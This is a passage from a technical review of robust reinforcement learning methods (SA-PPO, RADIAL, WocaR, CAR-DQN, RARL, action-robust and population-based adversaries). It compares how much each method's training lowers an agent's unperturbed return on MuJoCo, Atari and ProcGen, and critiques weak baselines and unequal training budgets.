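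RADIAL and WocaR had more mixed effects on clean return. Oikarinen and colleagues reported standard errors over 50 episodes, so the standard deviations for RADIAL in the next table are those errors multiplied by √50. RADIAL's attacked returns come from a single attack designed to change the action as much as possible, while WocaR's are the lowest across five attacks.

| Method and task | Clean return, standard PPO | Clean return, robust agent | Penalty | Attacked return, standard PPO | Attacked return, robust agent |
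|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL, Hopper | 2,741 ± 890 | 3,738 ± 31 | −36% | 1,524 | 3,252 |
| RADIAL, Walker2d | 3,635 ± 359 | 5,252 ± 74 | −44% | 1,283 | 4,475 |
| RADIAL, HalfCheetah | 5,566 ± 62 | 4,724 ± 75 | 15% | 1,484 | 4,009 |
| WocaR, Hopper | 3,167 ± 542 | 3,616 ± 99 | −14% | 160 | 2,390 |
| WocaR, Walker2d | 4,472 ± 635 | 4,156 ± 495 | 7% | 804 | 2,722 |
| WocaR, Ant | 5,687 ± 758 | 5,596 ± 225 | 2% | −2,580 | 3,164 |
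| WocaR, HalfCheetah | 7,117 ± 98 | 6,032 ± 68 | 15% | −660 | 4,269 |

WocaR's clean-return penalty on Ant is indistinguishable from zero, with a 95 percent interval from −2 to 5 percent. On Walker2d, the interval is 2 to 12 percent. Liang and colleagues trained 30 agents per method and reported one with middling performance.

Liang and colleagues' comparison has two weaknesses. The clean returns and standard deviations of their standard agents match those in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper on all four robots, so they are probably from the same agents or copied, not a new measurement of standard PPO. Liang and colleagues also describe the standard agents as feedforward networks and the WocaR agents as recurrent ones. Recurrent networks raised ATLA's clean return on every robot, so they may make WocaR's penalty look smaller than it is.

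### The case that robustness terms improve clean return

Zhang and colleagues concluded from their Humanoid results that a robustness term can help even without an adversary. Standard training rarely finds the policy with the highest clean return, so a term that makes good policies easier to find could raise clean return even though it changes the objective. If standard training did find that policy, adding the term could not improve clean return.

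Smoothing could plausibly explain this. If a walking robot's motor commands change sharply between two similar postures, a small wobble can lead to a bad command and then a fall. The SA term discourages such changes. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that it made policies smoother, since the upper limits on how far an attack could change the action were a few times smaller for SA-DDPG than for the other DDPG agents on all five tasks.

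The spread in scores between episodes supports this explanation. In Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, an episode ends when the robot falls, so occasional falls produce a few very low scores. The standard deviation fell from 542 points to 2 on Hopper with convex relaxation and from 1,074 to 26 on Humanoid with SGLD, so the robust agents evidently performed almost the same way every time.

But fewer falls can't explain the whole gain on Humanoid. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the standard agent's observations, it earned 5,648 points with a standard deviation of only 87, so it probably almost never fell. If this is roughly what the agent earns when it stays upright, falls lowered its clean-test score by about 380 points, and most of SA-PPO's 1,353-point lead must have come from a better gait, which smoothing might produce by making training more stable.

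Humanoid is also the task where a lucky training run is least likely to explain the gain, as Zhang and colleagues reported that SA-PPO consistently improved on the baseline across 15 or more training runs per method. Both agents trained for 10 million steps. The standard agent was carefully tuned, with settings from an earlier group's search for the best PPO settings, and SA-PPO used them unchanged. SA-PPO had an additional setting to tune, κ, which may have given it a small advantage.

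### The case that weak baselines explain the gains

The largest gain in the tables, 143 percent for SA-DDPG on Walker2d, is the least convincing. The standard DDPG agent averaged 1,870 points with a standard deviation of 1,418, so it evidently walked well in some episodes and failed in others. The robustness term may have fixed a failing DDPG agent, but SA-DDPG's 4,540 points were still slightly below the 4,620 that standard PPO earned on the same robot in the same paper.

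The choice of agents adds to the doubt, because Zhang and colleagues picked each DDPG agent from 11 by its return under attack, so the standard agent's clean return could be far from typical. The gain on Ant has the same weakness, since the standard DDPG agent earned only 1,487 points, with a standard deviation of 850.

Low baselines also inflate RADIAL's gains. Oikarinen and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' implementation of PPO and trained for twice as many steps, yet their standard agents scored lower on both Hopper and Walker2d. Measured against Zhang and colleagues' standard agents, RADIAL's gain falls from 36 to 18 percent on Hopper and from 44 to 14 percent on Walker2d.

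On Hopper, all three PPO methods improved clean return, but these gains are probably not all independent. The standard PPO agents used as baselines for SA-PPO and WocaR have the same mean and standard deviation after rounding, so they are probably the same agent. If that agent performed worse than standard PPO usually does, both gains are overstated. RADIAL had a separate baseline, but that one was even weaker.

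Across both tables, robust agents tend to outscore standard agents where the standard agent's returns were unsteady. In seven comparisons, the standard agent's standard deviation was at least 17 percent of its mean, and the robust agent scored higher in all but one, DDPG on Hopper. The three steadiest standard agents had standard deviations below 2 percent of their means. Compared with them, RADIAL and WocaR each scored 15 percent lower on HalfCheetah, while SA-PPO on Walker2d scored 3 percent lower with convex relaxation and 6 percent higher with SGLD. This pattern fits the smoothing explanation, because smoothing can prevent more falls when an agent is unsteady. But it also fits the simpler explanation that some baselines came from poor training runs, which almost any retraining would have improved.

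HalfCheetah helps show how much the term lowers clean return when there are no falls to prevent, because its episodes always run for their full length. Its standard agents performed consistently, and the two 15 percent penalties, which come from different methods and baselines, are both far larger than the variation between episodes. The standard agents weren't already smooth, since an attack on their actions at the training budget cut their returns by about three quarters in both papers. Making these policies less sensitive therefore reduced clean return.

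Zhang and colleagues suggested that the SA term helps most on robots with many inputs, such as Humanoid and Ant. The other results don't support this. WocaR gained nothing on Ant, while all three PPO methods gained on Hopper, which has far fewer inputs.

Even where smoothing helps, more of it isn't always better. Liang and colleagues found that raising κ_wst improved the worst attacked return but lowered clean return. In their videos, the WocaR agent on Walker2d learned to keep its body low, which probably makes it more stable but may also reduce its clean return by slowing it down.

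One could test the smoothing explanation directly by penalising the policy's response to random shifts instead of the worst ones, then comparing clean returns over many training runs. If random smoothing raised Humanoid's return by as much as SA-PPO did, SA-PPO's gain would have little to do with adversaries. Zhang and colleagues mention another group that was then using a similar smoothness penalty to improve generalisation rather than robustness.

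## Penalties in Atari and other games played from pixels

In the MuJoCo tasks, almost any shift in the observation changes the motor commands a little. A DQN agent playing an Atari game is less sensitive because it always takes the action with the highest estimated value Q. An attack that shifts these estimates changes the agent's play only if a different action comes out on top. In Zhang and colleagues' bound on the damage from an attack, the distance between the policies with and without the attack is therefore 0 if the top action stays the same and 1 if it changes. Robust training only has to keep the same action on top, so it should reduce clean return less than in MuJoCo.

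### Keeping the best action on top

SA-DQN, the DQN version of Zhang and colleagues' method, adds this term to the loss:

R_DQN = sum over s of max{ max over s′ and a ≠ a* of [Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a*)], −c }

Here a* is the top action on the clean image s, s′ is any image within the budget, and c is a small positive margin. Suppose the network rates "up" at 2.0 and "down" at 1.6 on the clean image, but an attack can change the ratings to 1.7 and 1.9. The attacked image then adds 0.2 to the term. Training pushes the ratings apart until "up" leads by at least c on every allowed image, after which the term has no further effect. As in the robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues searched for the worst image with either gradient steps or convex relaxation.

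Oikarinen and colleagues object to the fixed margin, which they give as 1, because many moves in a game barely matter. If an agent wastes one step and then plays on as before, all its later rewards arrive one step late, which reduces their value by 1 percent with a discount factor of 0.99. The true gap in value between a good move and a wasted one is then 0.01 × Q, far below 1 unless Q is close to 100. To reach the margin, the network has to overestimate the value of the top action or underestimate the values of the others. Oikarinen and colleagues found that SA-DQN consistently overestimated its future reward during an episode of Freeway.

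Their own method, RADIAL-DQN, scales the margin to the gap. Interval bounds give a lowest and a highest value, Q_low and Q_high, that each action's estimate could take under attack. For the action a that the agent took and every alternative b, the method calculates

D(b) = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))

O(b) = max(0, Q_high(s, b) − Q_low(s, a) + D(b)/2)

and L_worst is the average over recorded steps of the sum of D(b) × O(b). O measures how far the two ranges overlap, including a margin of half the gap, and D measures how much worse the alternative is. If a has a value of 5.0 and a range from 4.6 to 5.4, an alternative with a value of 4.0 and a range up to 4.3 costs 1.0 × (4.3 − 4.6 + 0.5) = 0.2. An alternative with a value of 4.9 and a range up to 5.2 overlaps much more but costs only 0.1 × (5.2 − 4.6 + 0.05) = 0.065, since choosing it by mistake would do little harm. RADIAL-DQN gives the standard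 loss a weight κ of 0.8 and L_worst the remaining 0.2.

### Clean scores on four Atari games

The table compares these methods with two earlier ones, using figures that Zhang and colleagues reported. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, trained DQN on attacked images, with half of the frames attacked in the version compared here. Fischer, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to play and a second to copy its choices in a way that resists perturbed images.

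The perturbation budget is 1/255 throughout. Percentages in brackets are clean-return penalties relative to the standard agent above them in the table, with returns measured from −21 in Pong and from zero in the other games. For the RoadRunner baseline, both halves of the table use Oikarinen and colleagues' test of the standard network that Zhang and colleagues released.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
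|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN, 2020 paper | 21.0 | 34.0 | 1,308 | 43,390 |
| DQN, half of frames attacked | 10.1 (26%) | 25.4 (25%) | 1,126 (14%) | 22,944 (47%) |
| Imitation | 19.7 (3%) | 32.9 (3%) | 239 (82%) | 12,107 (72%) |
| SA-DQN, gradient search | 21.0 (0%) | 33.9 (0%) | 1,245 (5%) | 34,032 (22%) |
| SA-DQN, convex relaxation | 21.0 (0%) | 30.0 (12%) | 1,235 (6%) | 44,638 (−3%) |
| Standard DQN, RADIAL paper | 21.0 | 33.9 | 1,326 | 43,390 |
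| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 (0%) | 33.2 (2%) | 1,350 (−2%) | 44,495 (−3%) |

Training on attacked images reduced clean return in every game and gave almost no protection against attack. Under attack, these agents scored −21 in Pong, 0 in Freeway, 9 in BankHeist and 14 in RoadRunner. On clean images, they still kept at least half of their clean score in RoadRunner and more in the other games, whereas the PPO robots in the same paper lost nearly all of theirs.

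The two large penalties for imitation, in BankHeist and RoadRunner, are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues compared the earlier publication's scores with those of their own standard agent. If the imitation group's standard agents were also weak in these games, the true penalties are smaller.

SA-DQN's clean-return penalty depends on how it searches for the worst image. The version with gradient search loses 22 percent in RoadRunner, while the version with convex relaxation loses nothing in RoadRunner but 12 percent in Freeway. Both versions use the same fixed margin, so the margin alone can't explain the Freeway loss. Convex relaxation may make the margin harder to satisfy, because its bounds tend to be too wide. The agent with convex relaxation scored 30 in all 50 test episodes of Freeway, and no attack within the budget could have changed any of its actions.

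RADIAL-DQN's clean scores are close to the baseline in all four games. Its 3 percent gain in RoadRunner is not statistically distinguishable from zero, with a 95 percent interval from a 4 percent loss to a 9 percent gain.

Oikarinen and colleagues also applied their loss to A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which learns action probabilities from many games running in parallel. RADIAL-A3C had no penalty in Pong, a 7 percent penalty in BankHeist (1,037 points against 1,109) and a 1 percent gain in RoadRunner (34,825 against 34,420). Compared with standard DQN, the penalties would be 22 percent in BankHeist and 20 percent in RoadRunner, but most of that shortfall comes from A3C itself. A3C did not learn to play Freeway.

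### The small penalties depend on the settings

Oikarinen and colleagues set RADIAL-DQN's margin to half the gap for simplicity and didn't tune it because it worked. They later tried other values on two games. In RoadRunner, a margin of a quarter of the gap lowered the score to 20,385, a penalty of 53 percent, and a margin of three quarters lowered it to 4,870, a penalty of 89 percent. In BankHeist, the smaller margin made no difference and the larger one led to a penalty of 32 percent.

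The agents with the largest margin earned the same score at every attack strength tested, 896 points in BankHeist and 4,870 in RoadRunner. Oikarinen and colleagues think the strict margin made the policy collapse into a very simple one. Something similar seems to have happened when they trained DQN with RADIAL-PPO's approach, an upper bound on the standard loss. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, that agent earned 21.75 points with or without an attack, a clean-return penalty of 36 percent. An agent that ignored the traffic and kept walking would also be unaffected by changes to the image. These agents resemble the random policy in the three-state example, which is perfectly robust because it ignores its observations.

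The penalty also depends on how the bounds are calculated. Replacing interval bounds with a more computationally intensive method lowered RADIAL-DQN's RoadRunner score to 35,240, a penalty of 19 percent, but raised its Freeway score from 33.2 to 34.0. With plain interval bounds, SA-DQN scored zero in BankHeist. The small penalties in the main table therefore describe particular configurations that worked, and similar configurations can have much larger penalties.

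### Training on the largest error

SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN both add a second goal to the ordinary one, and the two goals may conflict. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that a single goal is enough. They prove that if no allowed change to the image alters the best action, the best clean policy is also the best policy under attack. Li, Lv and colleagues later relied on the same condition.

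Standard DQN already aims at the best clean policy, and Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute its fragility to how it measures its mistakes. For a recorded step, the target T is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and DQN trains Q(s, a) to match T on average. They construct an environment where almost every true image has a misleading one near it, even though the average error is tiny. The errors occur in narrow spikes that the agent rarely visits but an attacker can find. A tiny maximum error rules out such spikes.

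Their method, CAR-DQN, therefore minimises

L = sum over i of w_i × max over s′ of |T_i − Q(s′, a_i)|

For each recorded step i, the method finds the allowed image s′ on which the estimate is furthest from the target. Steps with larger errors get larger weights w_i, and λ controls how much larger. At λ = 0, only the worst step in a batch counts, and as λ grows towards infinity, the weights become equal.

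Li, Zhang and colleagues also retrained the earlier methods. All agents scored 21.0 in Pong, and the other clean scores and penalties were:

| Agent | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 33.9 | 1,317 | 41,492 |
| SA-DQN, gradient search | 33.6 (1%) | 1,249 (5%) | 33,380 (20%) |
| SA-DQN, convex relaxation | 30.0 (12%) | 1,236 (6%) | 46,372 (−12%) |
| CAR-DQN, gradient search | 34.0 (0%) | 1,307 (1%) | 49,700 (−20%) |

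SA-DQN's penalties in Freeway, and in RoadRunner with gradient search, are almost the same as in the original paper, so they are probably real effects of the method. CAR-DQN has no clear penalty in any game and gains 20 percent in RoadRunner, with an interval of 13 to 26 percent that reflects variation between episodes. It also scored 43,286 points there under a gradient attack, about twice as many as SA-DQN with the same search.

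Part of the RoadRunner gain may come from extra training rather than robustness. Li, Zhang and colleagues started every robust agent from the released standard network, which had trained for 6 million steps, and trained it for another 4.5 million. The standard agent in the table didn't get the extra steps. Oikarinen and colleagues used the same schedule for RADIAL-DQN. SA-DQN with convex relaxation gained 12 percent in this comparison but only 3 percent in Zhang and colleagues' paper, where both agents trained for 6 million frames, as one would expect if extra training helps. CAR-DQN's lead shrinks to 7 percent when it is compared with the SA-DQN agent that had the same number of extra steps.

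The missing control is a standard agent with 4.5 million more steps of ordinary training. The closest experiment in the paper compares CAR-DQN with an agent trained on the average error, which scored 43,795 in RoadRunner. But that agent's BankHeist result, 1,325.5 with a standard error of 5.7, is identical to Oikarinen and colleagues' result for the released network, so it may be the same network without further training.

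CAR-DQN is also sensitive to λ. In RoadRunner, a version using interval bounds scored 49,500 with λ = 1, 25,160 with λ = 0, and 40,890 when all steps counted equally. The agent trained on the average error scored 43,795, so these results are a gain of 13 percent and losses of 43 and 7 percent, respectively. Scores were similar for λ between 0.5 and 10, a range wide enough that a user is unlikely to choose a value outside it.

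*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the approach to PPO and describes a possible source of instability. The true target for a perturbed image is unknown, so the method uses the clean image's target. Once the training error is smaller than the difference between these two targets, reducing it further may increase the true error.

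### Voting over noisy images

Another way to stabilise an agent is randomised smoothing. At every step, the agent adds random noise to many copies of the image, picks an action for each copy and takes the most common choice. A small attack can change only some of the votes, so smoothing comes with a guarantee. If the top two actions get shares p₁ and p₂ of the votes, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no shift with an overall length below

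R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can change the action, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

Earlier work applied smoothing to agents that had already been trained. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) measured how this affects clean return in Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. They normalised the scores so that the standard agent averaged 1. The average penalty is therefore the shortfall from 1.

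| Agent | Penalty without smoothing | Penalty with smoothing added at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 0% | 58% |
| SA-DQN | 5% | 66% |
| RADIAL-DQN | 7% | 69% |
| WocaR-DQN | 14% | 75% |

The agents had not been trained on noisy images, and even those with robust training performed poorly on them. Adding smoothing to robust agents therefore lowered their clean return far more than the robust training itself had.

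S-DQN, by Sun and colleagues, adds a denoiser network that removes the noise from the images before the agent chooses an action. Training changes only the denoiser. The average penalty fell to 1 percent, with clean scores of 20.4 in Pong, 34.0 in Freeway and 47,480 in RoadRunner. Keeping the original Q-network probably explains most of this, because a good denoiser gives it nearly the same images it was trained on.

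This version isn't strictly adversarial training, because the noise is random. When Sun and colleagues trained the denoiser against attacks as well, the penalty rose to about 6 percent. Return under attack improved for budgets up to 0.05, about 13 times the usual 1/255. Under a gradient attack at 0.05, the more damaging of the two attacks tested, the agent kept 45 percent of the standard agent's clean return, compared with 38 percent for the version trained on random noise. Sun and colleagues left out BankHeist, where most robust agents in the other papers had at least a small loss.

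### Familiar and unfamiliar levels in ProcGen

Atari agents are tested in the same game they trained on. ProcGen, a set of games with automatically generated levels, lets researchers train agents on some levels and test them on others. Oikarinen and colleagues trained standard PPO and RADIAL-PPO on 200 levels of three games, then tested each agent for 1,000 episodes on those levels and 1,000 on the full range of levels. Both methods trained for 25 million steps in total, which avoids the problem with the Atari comparison.

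A PPO agent outputs action probabilities, so in testing it can either always take the most likely action, as in the paper's main results, or sample actions from those probabilities, as it does in training.

| Game and levels | PPO, most likely action | RADIAL-PPO, most likely action | Penalty | PPO, random draw | RADIAL-PPO, random draw | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot, training | 30.20 | 28.03 | 7% | 28.11 | 24.59 | 13% |
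| FruitBot, unseen | 26.09 | 26.08 | 0% | 24.63 | 22.18 | 10% |
| CoinRun, training | 8.31 | 7.12 | 14% | 9.27 | 7.98 | 14% |
| CoinRun, unseen | 6.65 | 6.66 | 0% | 7.99 | 7.14 | 11% |
| Jumper, training | 8.69 | 6.59 | 24% | 8.90 | 8.09 | 9% |
| Jumper, unseen | 4.22 | 3.85 | 9% | 5.84 | 5.52 | 5% |

When the agents take the most likely action, the penalty on unseen levels disappears in two games and is within the noise in Jumper. This suggests that some of what the standard agent learned was specific to the 200 training levels. It may have memorised small visual details that distinguish those levels. Robust training discourages the agent from relying on small differences between images, so it would remove this knowledge first, and the knowledge is useless on new levels. If so, penalties measured on training levels overstate the loss of general skill, and the same could be true in Atari.

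However, when the agents draw their actions at random, RADIAL-PPO loses 10 percent on unseen levels of FruitBot and 11 percent in CoinRun, both clearly more than the variation between episodes. On unseen levels of CoinRun, the standard agent does much better with random draws (7.99 points) than without them (6.65), perhaps because an occasional random move frees it when it gets stuck. RADIAL-PPO benefits less. The scores in the main results are thus equal partly because the testing method held the standard agent back.

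RADIAL-PPO's scores fall less than standard PPO's between training and unseen levels in all three games, whichever way it picks its actions. But this may be because RADIAL-PPO learned less in training, so its scores had less room to fall. Stopping standard PPO early, when it matches RADIAL-PPO on the training levels, would show whether robust training reduces the drop beyond this effect.

Oikarinen and colleagues also varied the number of training levels in FruitBot. With only 10 levels, RADIAL-PPO did worse than standard PPO on unseen levels. With more levels, the two were close. This result counts against the overfitting explanation, because if robust training mainly prevented memorising, it should have helped most with 10 levels, where memorising should be the biggest problem.

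### What four games can measure

Most of the Atari evidence comes from the same four games. Fischer et al. and Zhang et al. used them, and later groups kept them to compare scores. Oikarinen et al. suspect that the original choice favoured games easy for Q-learning. Games that require long planning or finer distinctions between images might show larger penalties.

The standard agent already has a perfect score in Pong, and its 34 points in Freeway seem close to the maximum, because several agents reach exactly 34 in every episode. These two games leave little room for improvement, so averages across all four games are misleading. SA-DQN with convex relaxation has a mean penalty of about 4 percent, but it loses 12 percent in Freeway. Scores have the most room to rise or fall in RoadRunner, but it is also the noisiest game. Its scores vary by about 7,000 points between episodes, so even an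 average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 1,000.

The score also differs from what the agents learn to maximise. Oikarinen and colleagues and Li, Zhang and colleagues both clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so a large bonus counted no more than a single point. Two agents could earn the same clipped total but different game scores by collecting different kinds of reward. A penalty in RoadRunner or BankHeist may partly reflect a change in the kinds of reward the agent collects.

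Training length adds to the uncertainty. If 4.5 million extra steps did improve the RoadRunner agents, the standard agent was still learning when its training stopped at 6 million steps, and its score is a low baseline. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' training curves, the clean scores of SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN in BankHeist and of RADIAL-DQN in RoadRunner tended to fall as robust training went on, so stopping earlier would have given these methods smaller penalties.

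## Training against disturbed actions and changed physics

An agent that sees its surroundings correctly can still fail if its body doesn't respond to commands as it did in training. For example, a real robot may be heavier than its simulated model, or the floor may be more slippery. To prepare agents for this, researchers let an adversary push the robot, tamper with its motor commands or change its mass and friction during training. Two early methods of this kind had higher reported clean returns than standard training in most of the tasks tested. Later results are mostly averages over a range of masses and friction values, which makes them hard to compare with the early ones.

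### A second policy that pushes the robot

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, an extra force opposes the robot's motion wherever it touches the ground. An agent that can handle many harmful forces should therefore also handle many simulator errors.

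Their method, RARL, trains a second policy, the adversary, to find those forces. At each time step, both policies observe the true state. The agent chooses its motor commands, the adversary chooses forces on preselected parts of the body, such as the foot in Hopper or the torso and both feet in HalfCheetah, and the simulator applies both. As in the later ATLA method, the adversary receives the negative of the agent's reward, and each policy learns in turn while the other stays fixed. One iteration is one turn for each policy.

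In RARL, the adversary's maximum force serves as the perturbation budget, and setting it to zero gives standard training. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the agent from doing its task.

Pinto and colleagues trained both agents with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a predecessor of PPO that also limits how far a policy can move in one update. The standard agent trained without an adversary. For each task, the researchers trained 50 policies with each method and reported the best one's return without disturbances. Swimmer is a three-link robot that moves through a thick liquid. Numbers after ± are standard deviations.

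| Task | Standard TRPO, best policy | RARL, best policy | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 | −7% |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 | 1% |
| Hopper | 3,614 ± 2 | 3,590 ± 7 | 1% |
| Walker2d | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 | −8% |

RARL's gains on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and its tiny loss on Hopper are all clearly larger than the two standard deviations added together, so by this measure they are real. Its loss on Swimmer is about equal to that sum, so it is doubtful.

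However, the standard deviations describe only the best policy from each group of 50, so they leave out the differences between training runs. The best policy is also unrepresentative, because a method with erratic results can have a better top policy than a steadier method even if its average policy is worse.

Pinto and colleagues also plotted the average return over all 50 policies, which was higher for RARL than for TRPO on all four tasks other than InvertedPendulum. On Hopper, RARL's results also varied much less between runs. Its best agent there was slightly worse than TRPO's, so its higher average must come from having fewer poor agents. Someone who trained 50 Hopper agents and kept the best would therefore lose a little clean return by using RARL, but someone who trained only one could expect to gain. The size of that gain is unknown because the averages appear only as curves.

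The comparison may also favour RARL in training time. Both methods ran for 500 iterations on the harder tasks, but Pinto and colleagues don't give the number of agent updates in each RARL iteration. If each iteration included more than one, the RARL agents had more training.

Later groups found RARL difficult to train. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) predicts that training will be unstable because each player faces an opponent that keeps changing. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites earlier work in which RARL had trouble converging even on linear-quadratic problems, which have linear dynamics and a quadratic cost function and are among the simplest in control theory.

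### An adversary that shares the controls

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) let the adversary interfere with the agent's own commands, which avoids the need for some knowledge of a robot's weak points when choosing where to push it. They define two versions, each with a single setting α between 0 and 1.

In the probabilistic version, PR-MDP, the adversary sometimes acts instead of the agent. If π is the agent's policy and π̄ is the adversary's, the robot follows the mixture

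π_mix(a | s) = (1 − α) × π(a | s) + α × π̄(a | s)

With α = 0.1, the adversary controls the robot in one step out of ten on average. Tessler and colleagues compare this to sudden pushes.

In the noisy version, NR-MDP, the adversary interferes at every step. If the agent chooses the action a and the adversary chooses ā, the robot carries out

a_executed = (1 − α) × a + α × ā

This resembles a constant force, such as extra weight. In both versions, the agent maximises its return against the most harmful adversary, and α = 0 gives standard training.

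Tessler and colleagues built both versions on DDPG, with one network for the agent, one for the adversary and a shared critic. In PR-MDP, the critic learns to predict

r + γ × [(1 − α) × Q(s′, μ(s′)) + α × Q(s′, μ̄(s′))]

where μ and μ̄ are the definite actions that the two networks output. The critic thus gives a low value to states in which one bad command from the adversary would do lasting damage. The agent adjusts its actions to raise Q, and the adversary adjusts its own to lower it.

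Tessler and colleagues chose α = 0.1 for both versions after trying values from 0.01 to 0.2 on Hopper, with five training runs per setting. They then used the same settings on other MuJoCo robots. When tested without disturbance, both versions earned more than standard DDPG in most tasks, so the penalties were negative. The results appear only in graphs, so exact percentages aren't available. They name InvertedPendulum as an exception, where PR-MDP did worse than DDPG. They suggest that the Hopper settings didn't suit this task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole at all.

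As with SA-DDPG on Walker2d, some of these gains may come from a weak DDPG baseline.

Tessler and colleagues considered two ways an adversary might help. It could act as a regulariser, steering training towards policies that don't depend on exact commands. It could also improve exploration by taking the agent to states it would never reach by itself. PR-MDP agents beat the DDPG baseline even without the random noise that DDPG normally adds for exploration, so the adversary apparently provided enough variety.

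To separate the adversary's effect on data collection from its effect on the updates, one experiment let the agent collect its experience undisturbed and used the adversary only in the updates. NR-MDP kept most of its gain, which suggests that the gain came mainly from regularisation. PR-MDP needed the adversary during both data collection and updates.

Tessler and colleagues also tried giving the adversary more updates than the agent, which lowered performance, even though the order in which the two players optimise shouldn't matter in theory for PR-MDP. They suggest that either the agent received fewer updates within the same training time, or the stronger adversary drove it towards a poor solution early on. The second explanation is similar to the one Li and colleagues later gave for the large penalties of max-min training on observations.

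NR-MDP can also create a mismatch between training and clean tests. Suppose commands run from −1 to 1, α is 0.1, and the adversary always pushes backwards with ā = −1. To get a net command of 0.5, the agent has to choose about 0.67, since 0.9 × 0.67 − 0.1 ≈ 0.5. If the adversary is removed and the robot carries out the agent's command in full, the net command becomes 0.67, a third more than intended. The reported gains suggest that this overshooting did little harm in most tasks, or that other benefits outweighed it.

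Other groups had less success with these methods. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared its own method with PR-MDP and found that PR-MDP lacked robustness.

### Weaker and adjustable adversaries

Whether NR-MDP has a clean-return penalty seems to depend on α. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, trained NR-MDP agents with SAC (soft actor-critic), which also rewards the agent for varying its actions. They compared a strong adversary (α = 0.2) and a weak one (α = 0.01) with standard training on three MuJoCo robots. In the training environment, the strong adversary clearly reduced the return on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while the weak one left it about the same. When they changed physical parameters such as mass, agents trained with the strong adversary lost a smaller share of their return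 in most tasks. The return generally fell as α rose from 0 to 0.2, though not steadily. These results, too, appear only in graphs.

Their method, A2P, adjusts α during training so that the user doesn't have to search for a good value. It has four stages:

1. It measures the distance d between the agent's action and the adversary's.
2. It compares d with a moving average D of earlier distances.
3. It calculates b = sgn(D − d) × σ(|D − d|). The first factor is 1 if the distance is smaller than usual and −1 if it is larger, and σ converts the size of the difference into a step size.
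4. It adds c × b to α, where c is a fixed learning rate.

The adversary therefore gets more weight when its action is closer to the agent's than usual, and less when it is further away. Mixing the two actions moves the executed command by α × d, so this rule tends to keep the size of the disturbance steady. Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues say the opposite, that the rule weakens the attack when the actions are close. They report that A2P performed better than SAC when the physics changed, but this result doesn't show how much clean return A2P loses.

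Another approach limits how well the adversary chooses its disturbances. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023), a completely rational adversary produces the most robust agent in theory, but the equilibrium between two such players is hard to find. If the adversary is completely irrational, it acts at random, which leaves the agent with an ordinary maximisation problem but makes it less robust. The paper's method, QARL, trains the agent against a curriculum of adversaries with limited rationality. If strong adversaries trap agents in poor local optima, as Li and colleagues argue, limiting the adversary's rationality should also reduce the clean-return penalty.

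### Several adversaries instead of one

An agent trained against a single adversary can also overfit to it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the adversary follows a fixed rule, the robot can learn which wind to expect in each state and lean against it. When the wind stops, the robot still leans and may fall over.

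RAP trains the agent against a population of adversaries, picking one at random for each episode. The agent can't tell in advance which adversary it will face, so it has to walk in a way that works against all of them. As in NR-MDP, each adversary interferes with the motor commands. It adds at most 0.25 to a command that ranges from −1 to 1, without scaling down the agent's own part.

Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between training runs to check whether agents had adapted too closely to their opponents. Agents trained against one adversary did well against their own but very poorly against those from other runs. Agents trained against three adversaries did about equally well against all of them.

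They then removed the adversaries and varied the physics. The ranges in the table are multiples of the default mass and friction, and each return is an average over the whole range and ten training runs. Percentages in brackets are changes in return relative to standard PPO.

| Task | Mass range | Friction range | Standard PPO | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
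| Hopper | 0.7–1.3 | 0.7–1.3 | 1,182 | 1,094 (−7%) | 2,039 (+73%) | 2,021 (+71%) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5–1.5 | 0.1–0.9 | 5,659 | 5,593 (−1%) | 5,912 (+4%) | 6,323 (+12%) |
| Ant | 0.5–1.5 | 0.1–0.9 | 6,336 | 6,349 (0%) | 6,432 (+2%) | 6,438 (+2%) |

One adversary made almost no difference on HalfCheetah and Ant and slightly lowered the return on Hopper. This conflicts with RARL's results. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL did better because its designers chose where the adversary could push. But in a second set of tests, which gave different parts of the body different friction, one adversary raised the average return on Hopper from 472 to 913 points, and three adversaries raised it to 1,598.

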